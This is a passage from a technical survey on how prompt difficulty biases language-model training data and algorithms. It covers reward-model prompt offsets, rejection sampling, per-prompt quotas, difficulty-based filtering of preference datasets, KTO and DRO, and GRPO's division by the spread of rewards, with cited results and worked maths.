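Noise explains only part of the loss from subtracting a prompt's mean, which 12 reference answers estimate only roughly. When the study used the other rated answers to the same prompt as references, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one reference and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of references still leaves a loss of 0.10 to 0.17. The study also tried subtracting only a fraction of the mean, using half of the prompts to choose the fraction for the other half. The best fraction was zero in 11 of the 12 cases. The loss appeared whether the study kept 10% or 70% of the pool, and also when two commercial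 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, did the scoring.

### Training reward models with and without the prompt means

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models of their own, to see whether learning the prompt means improves selection. A reward model that learns from ratings usually minimizes the squared error between its scores r_j and the ratings h_j. For the n answers to one prompt, this error splits into two parts:

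(1/n) Σ (r_j − h_j)² = (1/n) Σ [ (r_j − r̄) − (h_j − h̄) ]² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where r̄ and h̄ are the prompt's mean score and mean rating. The first part concerns only differences between answers to the same prompt, and the second only the prompt's overall level. One version of the training kept both parts. Another replaced h̄ in the second part with the mean rating of a different prompt, chosen at random. The last dropped the second part.

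The training data covered 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. Each version had five training runs at each of two model sizes, with matched random seeds so the versions shared starting weights and data order. The test used 1,123 other prompts and again kept 30% of the answers. Within-prompt accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the human ratings.

| Model size | Prompt means in training | Average rating of kept answers | Within-prompt accuracy |
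|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At the larger size, training with the correct means raised the average rating by 0.118 points over training without them, with an interval of 0.072 to 0.160. The difference was positive in all five pairs of runs at both sizes. A random choice from the test pool would average 2.85 and a perfect one 3.81, so the larger model achieved 52% of the possible gain with the correct means and 39% without them. Permuted means, used as a control, did no better than omitting the means, so the benefit comes from matching each mean to its own prompt.

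The models without prompt means had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes. Popular benchmarks such as RewardBench measure this kind of accuracy, so a developer who relied on it would have picked a worse model for filtering a pool of responses to many prompts.

### A highly rated prompt may just be an easy one

The prompt-level part of a score can therefore carry real information about quality, so removing it doesn't always make the score more accurate. But quality here means the average rating of a prompt's answers, which isn't the same as difficulty. Ratings may be low because the task is hard, the request is vague, or the annotator is strict.

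The prompt-level part also matters more in some datasets than in others. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in ratings. In its successor, HelpSteer2, they account for an estimated share close to zero, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. On data like HelpSteer2, choosing responses by raw score favours some prompts without any matching gain in rated quality. The cause of the contrast is unclear because the two datasets differ in their answers, annotators and rating procedure.

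Another test in the study comes closer to measuring difficulty. It used IFEval, which has 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, and six answers to each prompt from the same two small models. A prompt's average quality in this test is the two models' success rate on it. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the share of kept answers that passed the check by 6 to 11 percentage points.

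That may not be harmful, because choosing easy prompts is the simplest way to do well on this measure. On 218 of the prompts, all six answers from the two models passed, which gives 1,308 passing answers for only 974 places. A selection could therefore score 100% using only these prompts, but a policy trained on it would learn little about the instructions it finds hard.

No one has shown that the better-rated selection also produces a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected training data with and without the subtraction and trained policies on each set with DPO. These policies won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, and the AI judges did not prefer either policy over the other. Training had little visible effect in either case, so this test was unlikely to detect a difference. The results also don't carry over to reinforcement learning, where the expected update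 depends only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### How rejection sampling collects easy prompts

Sampling several answers per prompt and training only on the correct ones is usually called rejection sampling. In the earlier example, it gave nine training examples from the easy prompt for every one from the hard prompt. A hard prompt may also give none. With a success rate of p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, or 35% for ten attempts at p = 0.1.

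*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set with answers from GPT-3.5. The paper examined the part built from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Level 5, the hardest, has the most original problems but only 10.5% of the new answers. The method produced no correct answer for 51.1% of the Level 5 problems.

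Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, found that the imbalance mostly persists when a model trains repeatedly on its own correct answers, even though hard problems should become easier. In one experiment on science questions, the model trained on hard questions once or twice in ten rounds and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Of the quarter of questions with the least training, an average of 72% across six datasets were still in the bottom quarter three rounds later.

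However, more examples from easy prompts do not always push the policy harder towards those prompts. If a policy trains on its own fresh correct answers, all with equal weight, the expected first step is the same as with raw rewards of 1 and 0. In the earlier example, those rewards trained the policy equally on the easy and hard prompts, because the easy prompt produced more correct answers but a smaller step for each. This balance disappears when a stronger model writes the answers. Suppose the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% on the hard one, while the model in training succeeds only 10% of the time on each. Every correct answer then gives a step of 0.90, and the easy prompt supplies nine times as many correct answers as the hard one.

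This may help explain why rejection sampling can work well when a policy learns from its own answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) tested a version of RAFT (Reward-Ranked Fine-Tuning) that keeps every correct answer. With clipping and a correction for outdated samples, RAFT averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 56.3% for GRPO. RAFT learned faster at first, but then its answers became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

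The original RAFT (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) avoids the imbalance altogether by keeping only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Dong and colleagues point out that reward models learn from comparisons within a prompt, so it makes sense to treat each prompt separately. The drawback is that a prompt with only bad answers still contributes one of them.

### What quotas per prompt change

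The simplest quota applies after sampling. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) had hundreds of correct solutions to many easy problems but few to hard ones. To make a smaller training set, they cycled through the problems, taking one remaining solution from each on every pass. This gave better results than drawing solutions at random from the whole pool.

Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling until each prompt met its quota of correct answers. In their uniform version, the quota is 40 for every prompt. In the second, it grows in proportion to the share of failed attempts, from at least one correct answer per prompt up to 192 for the hardest prompts. They compared both versions with ordinary rejection sampling, using the same model to write the answers and about 590,000 examples in each training set. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

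| Model trained | Ordinary rejection sampling | Equal quotas | Larger quotas for hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The gains are good evidence that the mix of prompts matters, because the size of the training set and the source of the answers stayed the same. They are large for the two weaker models but only about one point for the two stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. Favouring hard prompts slightly hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than with ordinary rejection sampling.

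Hard prompts seem to need many examples each. When Tong and colleagues added one correct answer for every prompt that ordinary rejection sampling had missed, accuracy on MATH barely improved. But in small training sets that otherwise favoured hard prompts, ensuring that each easy prompt had at least one answer raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points.

To meet the quotas, Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million answers, which took about 160 days of computing on a single A100 processor. *DART-Math* treats this as a one-time effort, since others can reuse the data. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme that takes less computation, with rounds of 2, 10 and 100 attempts and only the harder problems going on to the later rounds. A problem with a 2% success rate would have about a 90% chance of at least one correct answer after all three rounds.

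In programming tasks, where each attempt is long and expensive, developers more often cap the number of answers they keep per task. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes making 30 attempts at each task and limiting how many successful ones enter the training set. A low cap left too little data, while a high one skewed the data towards easy tasks again.

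Favouring hard prompts can also lower the quality of the data. Koh and colleagues found that it increased the share of answers with a correct result but faulty reasoning by 9%. To counter this, they prioritised questions the model hadn't attempted recently and mixed in more easy ones while the model was still weak, which produced the best accuracy on all six of their benchmarks. *HS-STaR* (2025) also argues against concentrating on the hardest problems. In its experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, extra attempts helped most on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

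No quota helps with a task that the model never solves. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) notes that in a programming experiment with four attempts per task, the extra attempts added training data only for tasks that the model solved at least once. Toshniwal and colleagues got around this limit in part by giving the model a reference solution as a hint. Given the full solution, the model often just copied the final answer, so they replaced the numbers in the intermediate steps with symbols. With these hints, the share of MATH problems with at least one correct solution rose from 80.1% to 85.9% for the same number of attempts.

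Models can also learn from failed attempts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a second language model judge each step of a failed programming attempt. They then trained the policy on the sound steps, keeping the faulty ones as context but excluding them from the loss. This improved the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when they discarded failed attempts.

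## Prompt difficulty in public preference datasets

Many developers filter a public preference dataset instead of generating their own data. Prompt offsets don't affect DPO, but a filter that compares scores or difficulty ratings across prompts changes which prompts the policy trains on. Two 2025 studies of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts, measured difficulty in different ways and reached opposite conclusions about whether hard prompts are worth keeping.

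### Scores that rise with rated difficulty

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audited five open DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated the difficulty of each prompt from very easy to very hard. It also rated how well the prompt was written and assigned it to one of 12 task types. FsfairX, a reward model trained on preference pairs, then scored each prompt's preferred and rejected answers.

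The rating model labeled most prompts medium or hard. Among pairs where the reward model FsfairX scored the preferred answer higher, Djuhera and colleagues found that the average score rose with rated difficulty for both preferred and rejected answers. Code-Preference-Pairs departed from this pattern. It has more than 55,000 pairs, each with one correct program and one with deliberate bugs. Djuhera and colleagues note that the two programs often differ only in their comments. That could explain a small gap between their scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why the scores vary differently with difficulty in this dataset.

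Scores generally rose with prompt difficulty, the opposite of what we would expect if low scores indicated hard prompts. One possible explanation is that the answers to hard prompts really are better. Scores also rose with prompt quality, and a detailed, well-specified request may be harder yet easier to answer well. Another possible explanation is length, since hard prompts tend to need longer answers and many reward models favour those. A third is the reward model's free prompt offset, which could rise with difficulty even if the answers were no better.

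All three explanations would raise the scores of preferred and rejected answers together, so the trend cannot distinguish between them. Comparing answers of equal length would test the second explanation, and human ratings on a common scale would help separate the first from the third. Djuhera and colleagues also used a second reward model, from the Skywork family, but they compared only the gaps between preferred and rejected scores, where the offset cancels.

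The cause matters because Djuhera and colleagues' own filter compares scores across prompts. They built a new dataset, UltraMix, by removing very easy and poorly written prompts, along with pairs whose recorded preference FsfairX contradicted. They then dropped pairs whose preferred answer scored below the 25th percentile of its dataset, or below the 80th for code. The offset therefore partly determines which prompts pass this threshold. The first version of UltraMix had too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts, and they had to add some back.

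The final version of UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the largest of its five source datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks after training on UltraMix and 54.0 after training on TuluDPO. This gain comes from a combination of filters, so it doesn't show that the score threshold helped or that hard prompts make better training data.

### Hard prompts as low-scoring prompts

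Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, took difficulty from the scores themselves. They sampled ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the policy, scored them with a Skywork reward model and averaged:

D(x) = (1/10) Σ r(x, y_j)

A low D(x) indicates a hard prompt. If the scores came from a verifier, D(x) would be the usual estimate of the success rate. When they come from a reward model, D(x) also includes the prompt offset.

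Xiao and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and trained with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model.

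| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Sample of the rest (mean of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

When Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model on each quarter of the dataset, performance rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Dropping the hardest quarter from the full dataset also improved Tulu and Mistral slightly. But for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the hardest quarter worked almost as well as the rest. They attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but Tulu 3 8B is built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama network, so the difference must come from earlier training rather than size.

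Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.4 to 38.9 and Mistral's from 29.2 to 31.4, while keeping a random 30% lowered both. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the study also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose what share of prompts to keep. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full dataset were 1.3 and 1.9 points. Both benchmarks average over many prompts, so a model could improve on them while getting worse at hard requests.

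Other remedies failed on Tulu. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8, against 34.4 for random order. Choosing the preferred answer to hard prompts from 20 samples instead of five gave 33.2 to 33.6. Taking that answer from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.4 in one setting and 26.1 in another. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the cause is the policy's limited capacity, not poor preferred answers. But answers from another model differ in style from the policy's own, which could cancel a gain in quality. Low-scoring prompts may also just resemble the benchmark questions less.

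### Opposite rankings of the same prompts

The two measures of difficulty can rank the same prompts in opposite orders. Suppose a reward model gives answers to "Name a primary colour" an average score of 1 and answers to "Design a database for a hospital" an average of 4. A model that rates prompts will rate the database prompt as harder, but the colour question counts as harder by mean score because its average is lower. Subtracting 5 from every score on the database prompt lowers its average to −1 and makes the two measures agree. Preference data cannot show which set of scores is right, because it only compares answers to the same prompt and the subtraction leaves the differences between those answers unchanged.

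This seems to happen in practice. In the audit, FsfairX's scores on UltraFeedback's own answers rose with rated difficulty, so ranking prompts by mean score would tend to put those rated easy in the hard group.

Xiao and colleagues checked their difficulty measure by taking 200 prompts from each difficulty quarter and having GPT-4o rate how hard they were from 1 to 10. They sorted the ratings into four equal groups, which matched the original quarters in more than 85% of cases. That is surprisingly high, given that two reward models scoring the answers agreed on only about 62% of the hardest quarter.

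Several differences between the studies could explain this conflict. UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, including GPT-4, while Xiao and colleagues scored samples from a single small policy, which may do badly on hard prompts that GPT-4 handles well. The studies also used different rating models and different reward models, and the reward models may have different offsets. Scoring one set of answers with both reward models would show how much the offsets contribute.

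Both filters favour prompts whose answers score high, yet Djuhera and colleagues suggest that challenging prompts may strengthen alignment, while Xiao and colleagues recommend easy ones. Both sets of results would make sense if prompts with high-scoring answers made better DPO data for a reason other than difficulty, such as clearer wording.

### Selecting difficult pairs

Developers can also select pairs by how close the two answers are in quality. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measured this with the reward that a DPO-trained model implies, β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], where π is the model after DPO, π_ref is the model before it, and β is a constant. The gap for a pair is the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Any amount that a prompt adds equally to both rewards cancels in this subtraction.

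Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it on RewardBench. They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on the same pairs with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. All results in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Pairs | Reward model: smallest gaps / random 10% / all | DPO: smallest gaps / random 10% / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
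| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random 10% in all eight comparisons and often performed nearly as well as the full dataset. They also beat SDPO, a method by Gao and colleagues that selects pairs with a large margin because very difficult pairs can harm training. Length explains only part of the gain. The selected answers were somewhat longer than average, but a reward model trained on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs reached only 73.0% accuracy.

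The gains did not extend to the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the selected pairs did worse than random ones for three of the four datasets. For Skywork, accuracy was 61.4% with the selected pairs, 63.4% with random ones and 83.5% with the full dataset.

Qi and colleagues justify their choice by noting that DPO gives more weight to small positive gaps than to large ones. However, they rank pairs by the signed gap, so the first pairs selected are those with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model scores the rejected answer higher. FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs. If the selecting model does so about as often, the chosen 10% consists entirely of such pairs rather than pairs with small gaps.

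Pairs with a negative gap could be valuable corrections or labelling errors. Djuhera and colleagues took another dataset, HelpSteer3, and removed the pairs whose labels FsfairX contradicted. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.7 points for one model and 0.4 for another. Keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered the scores by 1.1 and 0.7 points. Both studies provide evidence against training only on easy pairs, but their results differ on pairs with a negative gap. Ranking pairs by the absolute size of the gap would show whether those with small gaps are useful on their own.

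### When prompt type goes together with the rater's objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that a feature of the prompt can distort preference labels if it affects which answer people prefer, or if it correlates with something else that does. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices can't easily separate the effect of the topic from the experts' own preference for technical answers.

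One experiment on this problem used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with two kinds of prompts. Raters judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness, and answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour by harmlessness. The confound here is the rater's objective, not difficulty. An expanded version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts.

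Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied ρ, the probability that the prompt type matches the rater's objective. At ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always match, as in the original data. Each of the six training sets had 30,000 pairs. All reward models received the objective, but not the prompt type, as an input.

The basic model processed the objective and the text together. A two-headed model built one representation of the text and used a separate output for each objective. An adversarial version added a small network trained to predict the objective from the representation. It also trained the representation to prevent accurate predictions, in order to make it discard information about prompt type. The table shows percent accuracy on new pairs, where 50 is chance.

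| ρ in training | Test pairs | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | type and objective match | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.5 | they differ | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | type and objective match | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.9 | they differ | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | type and objective match | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | they differ | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

At ρ = 1, all three models did little better than chance when type and objective differed. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would have hidden this failure, because type and objective match in all its pairs. The adversarial method helped at ρ = 0.9 but not at ρ = 1, where the training data had no mismatched examples. Collecting some mismatched examples worked better than changing the model, since even the basic model reached 60.0% at ρ = 0.5.

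The numbers come from small networks on top of a frozen language model and partly synthetic labels, so they may not apply to full-size reward models. Difficulty could cause the same kind of failure if hard prompts came mainly from experts with unusual preferences, but this experiment did not test that.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down and one answer per prompt

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers and more often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they don't cancel out prompt difficulty the way a comparison between two answers to the same prompt does. With only one answer per prompt, a thumbs down for a bad answer to an easy request can't be distinguished from a thumbs down for the model's best attempt at a request that almost always goes wrong.

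A training method therefore needs a reference point that separates good results from bad ones. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based theirs on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Let ρ_θ = log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] measure how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The loss is

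λ_D [1 − σ(β(ρ_θ − z₀))] for a desirable answer, and
λ_U σ(β(ρ_θ − z₀)) for an undesirable one,

where λ_D and λ_U are weights. The reference point z₀ is the average drift of the policy from the reference model. In practice, as *SLIME* (2026) explains, training estimates it from mismatched outputs within a batch, that is, by combining prompts with answers to other prompts. So z₀ reflects how far the policy has moved, not how well it usually does on a given prompt.

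Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) uses a separate reference point for each prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, start from the policy that earns the highest reward after a penalty for drifting from the reference model. That policy satisfies

r(x, y) − V(x) = τ log[ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ]

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and V(x) is a value that depends only on the prompt. V(x) is high when the reference model's answers tend to earn high rewards. DRO trains the policy and a second network for V together, by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides.

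Suppose answers to an easy prompt get a thumbs up 90% of the time and answers to a hard one 10%. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and z₀ is zero. With equal weights, KTO then pushes every answer up or down with the same force, which the table sets to 1. For DRO, the table assumes that V is accurate and that rewards are either 1 or 0.

| Prompt | Feedback | Share of answers | KTO | DRO |
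|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | up | 0.9 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Easy | down | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Hard | up | 0.1 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Hard | down | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |

On average, KTO pushes recorded answers to the easy prompt up by 0.8 and those to the hard prompt down by 0.8. With DRO, both averages are zero. This difference would hardly matter if the answers came from the current policy, because a baseline wouldn't change the expected update. But the answers in user logs usually come from an older or different model. In the earlier one-parameter example, a baseline b then adds −b(q − p) to the expected update, where q is the success rate of the recorded answers and p that of the policy. This term is zero only when the two rates are equal. Richemond and colleagues note more generally that removing V would bias the update.

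A separate V for each prompt is hard to learn when each prompt has only one answer, so the network has to estimate difficulty from similar prompts, as PPO's critic does. If it memorized each prompt's single rating, r − V would be zero everywhere and the policy would learn nothing.

### What the tests of KTO and DRO cover

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, so every prompt supplied one of each, and "desirable" meant better than another answer to the same prompt. This largely removes the effect of prompt difficulty from the labels, so the result is little evidence of how KTO would perform on real thumbs ratings. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Its separate weights for desirable and undesirable examples can correct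 for a general shortage of desirable examples, but not for a shortage that affects only hard prompts.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO and KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 language models with up to three billion parameters, and DRO clearly performed better. This fits the argument for a separate reference point, but DRO also has a different loss and can use graded ratings, whereas KTO needs yes-or-no labels.

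Later work has mostly extended KTO and DRO in other directions. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that don't generate text one token at a time, and keeps a reference point z₀. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) criticizes DRO for treating a whole answer as one action, which loses information about where rewards for individual steps occur. To test the effect of difficulty directly, researchers could collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on prompts with known success rates, then train KTO once with its usual z₀ and once with a separate reference point for each prompt.

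## GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within a prompt

A separate reference point for each prompt removes the prompt's average from its rewards. GRPO does this as well, and then rescales what is left. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm, defines the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers as

A_i = (R_i − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G).

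Subtracting the mean is harmless as long as an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that it changes the objective when answers earn a bonus for differing from each other, but ordinary correctness rewards contain no such bonus. The division is more contentious, because the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt. If a verifier gives rewards of 0 and 1 and k of the G answers are correct, it is

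σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The standard deviation of rewards within a group is largest when half the answers are correct, and it shrinks towards zero as the answers become all correct or all wrong. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore have small standard deviations, and dividing by these makes their advantages large.

DeepSeek originally drew 64 answers to each mathematics question and scored them with a reward model. With graded scores like these, the division can magnify trivial differences. Two answers that score 2.00 and 2.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two answers that score 0 and 5. The effect is limited when a verifier gives only rewards of 0 or 1. In a group of eight, σ is then either zero or at least 0.33, so when the rewards differ, the division multiplies an advantage by 2 for an even split and by at most 3.02, when one answer differs from the other seven.

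### The objection, and what its experiments isolated

If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four answers are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets +1.00 and each wrong answer gets −1.00.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias because questions with nearly uniform rewards, whether too easy or too hard, get more weight in the update. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the spread. It also removes a separate length bias, which arises because GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length and so penalizes long wrong answers too little.

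Dr. GRPO removes both GRPO's length bias and its division by the spread of rewards, and the experiments don't show which change mattered. One experiment trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. With Dr. GRPO, answers grew less in length, especially wrong ones, and accuracy was similar, as we'd expect from removing the length bias alone. A second comparison, on a Llama model with three billion parameters, also made both changes at once. The best Dr. GRPO model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its rivals differed in training data and other parts of the recipe, so that score doesn't show whether removing the division helped.

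Leaving out the division also makes the advantages smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly a factor of 3 for groups of eight and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. These figures apply to groups with a single correct answer. The factor is 2 when half the answers are correct. With plain gradient steps at a fixed learning rate, Dr. GRPO would therefore learn more slowly on every prompt. Most developers train language models with Adam or related optimizers, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This largely cancels a constant factor, but not one that differs between prompts in the same batch.

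### The update as a contrast between correct and wrong answers

The large advantage of a lone correct answer is only part of the story, because the other seven answers in its group have small ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the total. Write d_i for ∇log π(y_i | x), the direction that makes answer i more likely. Before any clipping, the prompt's update is the average of A_i d_i over the group. With k correct answers, the advantages take only two values:

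correct: (G − k)/(Gσ), wrong: −k/(Gσ).

Let d₊ be the average direction of the k correct answers and d₋ that of the G − k wrong ones. The update is then

(1/G) [ k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · d₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · d₋ ] = [ k(G − k)/(G²σ) ] (d₊ − d₋).

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², this simplifies to

σ (d₊ − d₋).

So the update equals σ(d₊ − d₋), the group's standard deviation times the contrast between correct and wrong answers. Without the division, it equals σ²(d₊ − d₋). The result is exact for any group size and any network, provided rewards are 0 or 1 and the answers come from the current policy.

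| Correct answers | Division by σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Coefficient of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | yes | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | yes | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 8 | no | +0.88 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | no | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

With the division, the group with one correct answer has a coefficient 66% as large as the evenly split group's, up from 44% without it.

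Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is exact only if the contrast has the same length in every group. The contrast is always 1 in the earlier one-parameter example, where d is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. In a real network, a contrast that relies on a single correct answer is noisier than one that averages four. The division balances this noise between prompts better than it balances the signal. If the directions of individual answers were only independent noise of equal size, the division would make the updates from all mixed groups equally long, because the squared advantages in a group always add up to G. Without it, the update from an evenly split group would be 1.5 times as long as the update from a group with one correct answer.

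### The objective behind the division

In a very large group, the share of correct answers approaches the success rate p, and σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). Let D be the expected direction of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient of p is p times the expected direction of a correct answer. By the baseline proof, the expected direction over all answers is zero. Combining these two facts gives

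∇p = p(1 − p) D.

Without the division, then, the expected update is ∇p, and the policy climbs towards a higher average success rate. With the division it is

√(p(1 − p)) D = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, which weights a small gain in success rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05. Raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to a prompt's term in the objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. The weight is symmetric around p = 0.5, so nearly solved prompts get as much extra weight as nearly hopeless ones, and going from 90% to 95% also adds 0.19.

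Bay and Yearick credit this large-group result to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025), which shows how to convert between an advantage formula and the objective it implicitly maximizes. Statisticians have long used the arcsine transformation on observed proportions because it makes their sampling error almost independent of the true proportion. A success rate measured on G answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), but after the transformation the error is roughly 1/√G for any p that isn't too close to 0 or 1.

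*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also compares other methods by the function of the success rate p that they maximize. Plain REINFORCE maximizes p, and rejection sampling approximately maximizes log p if each prompt has the same total weight in training, however many correct answers it supplied. A small gain in p then has weight 1/p, which is 20 at a success rate of 5% and about 1.05 at 95%, so this objective favours hard prompts but not easy ones.

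### Why papers disagree on whether GRPO neglects hard prompts

Two sources make opposite criticisms of how GRPO weights prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that dividing by the spread of rewards inflates the advantages of groups that split 7 to 1 and leaves evenly split prompts with too little influence. *MCPO* (2026) objects that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts of intermediate difficulty and downweights very easy and very hard ones, and calls this a "severe misallocation".

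Both descriptions are correct because they compare GRPO with different standards. The table gives the coefficient of the contrast in the large-group limit, as a fraction of its value at a 50% success rate.

| Success rate | With division, √(p(1 − p)) | Without division, p(1 − p) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.7 |
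| 5% or 95% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

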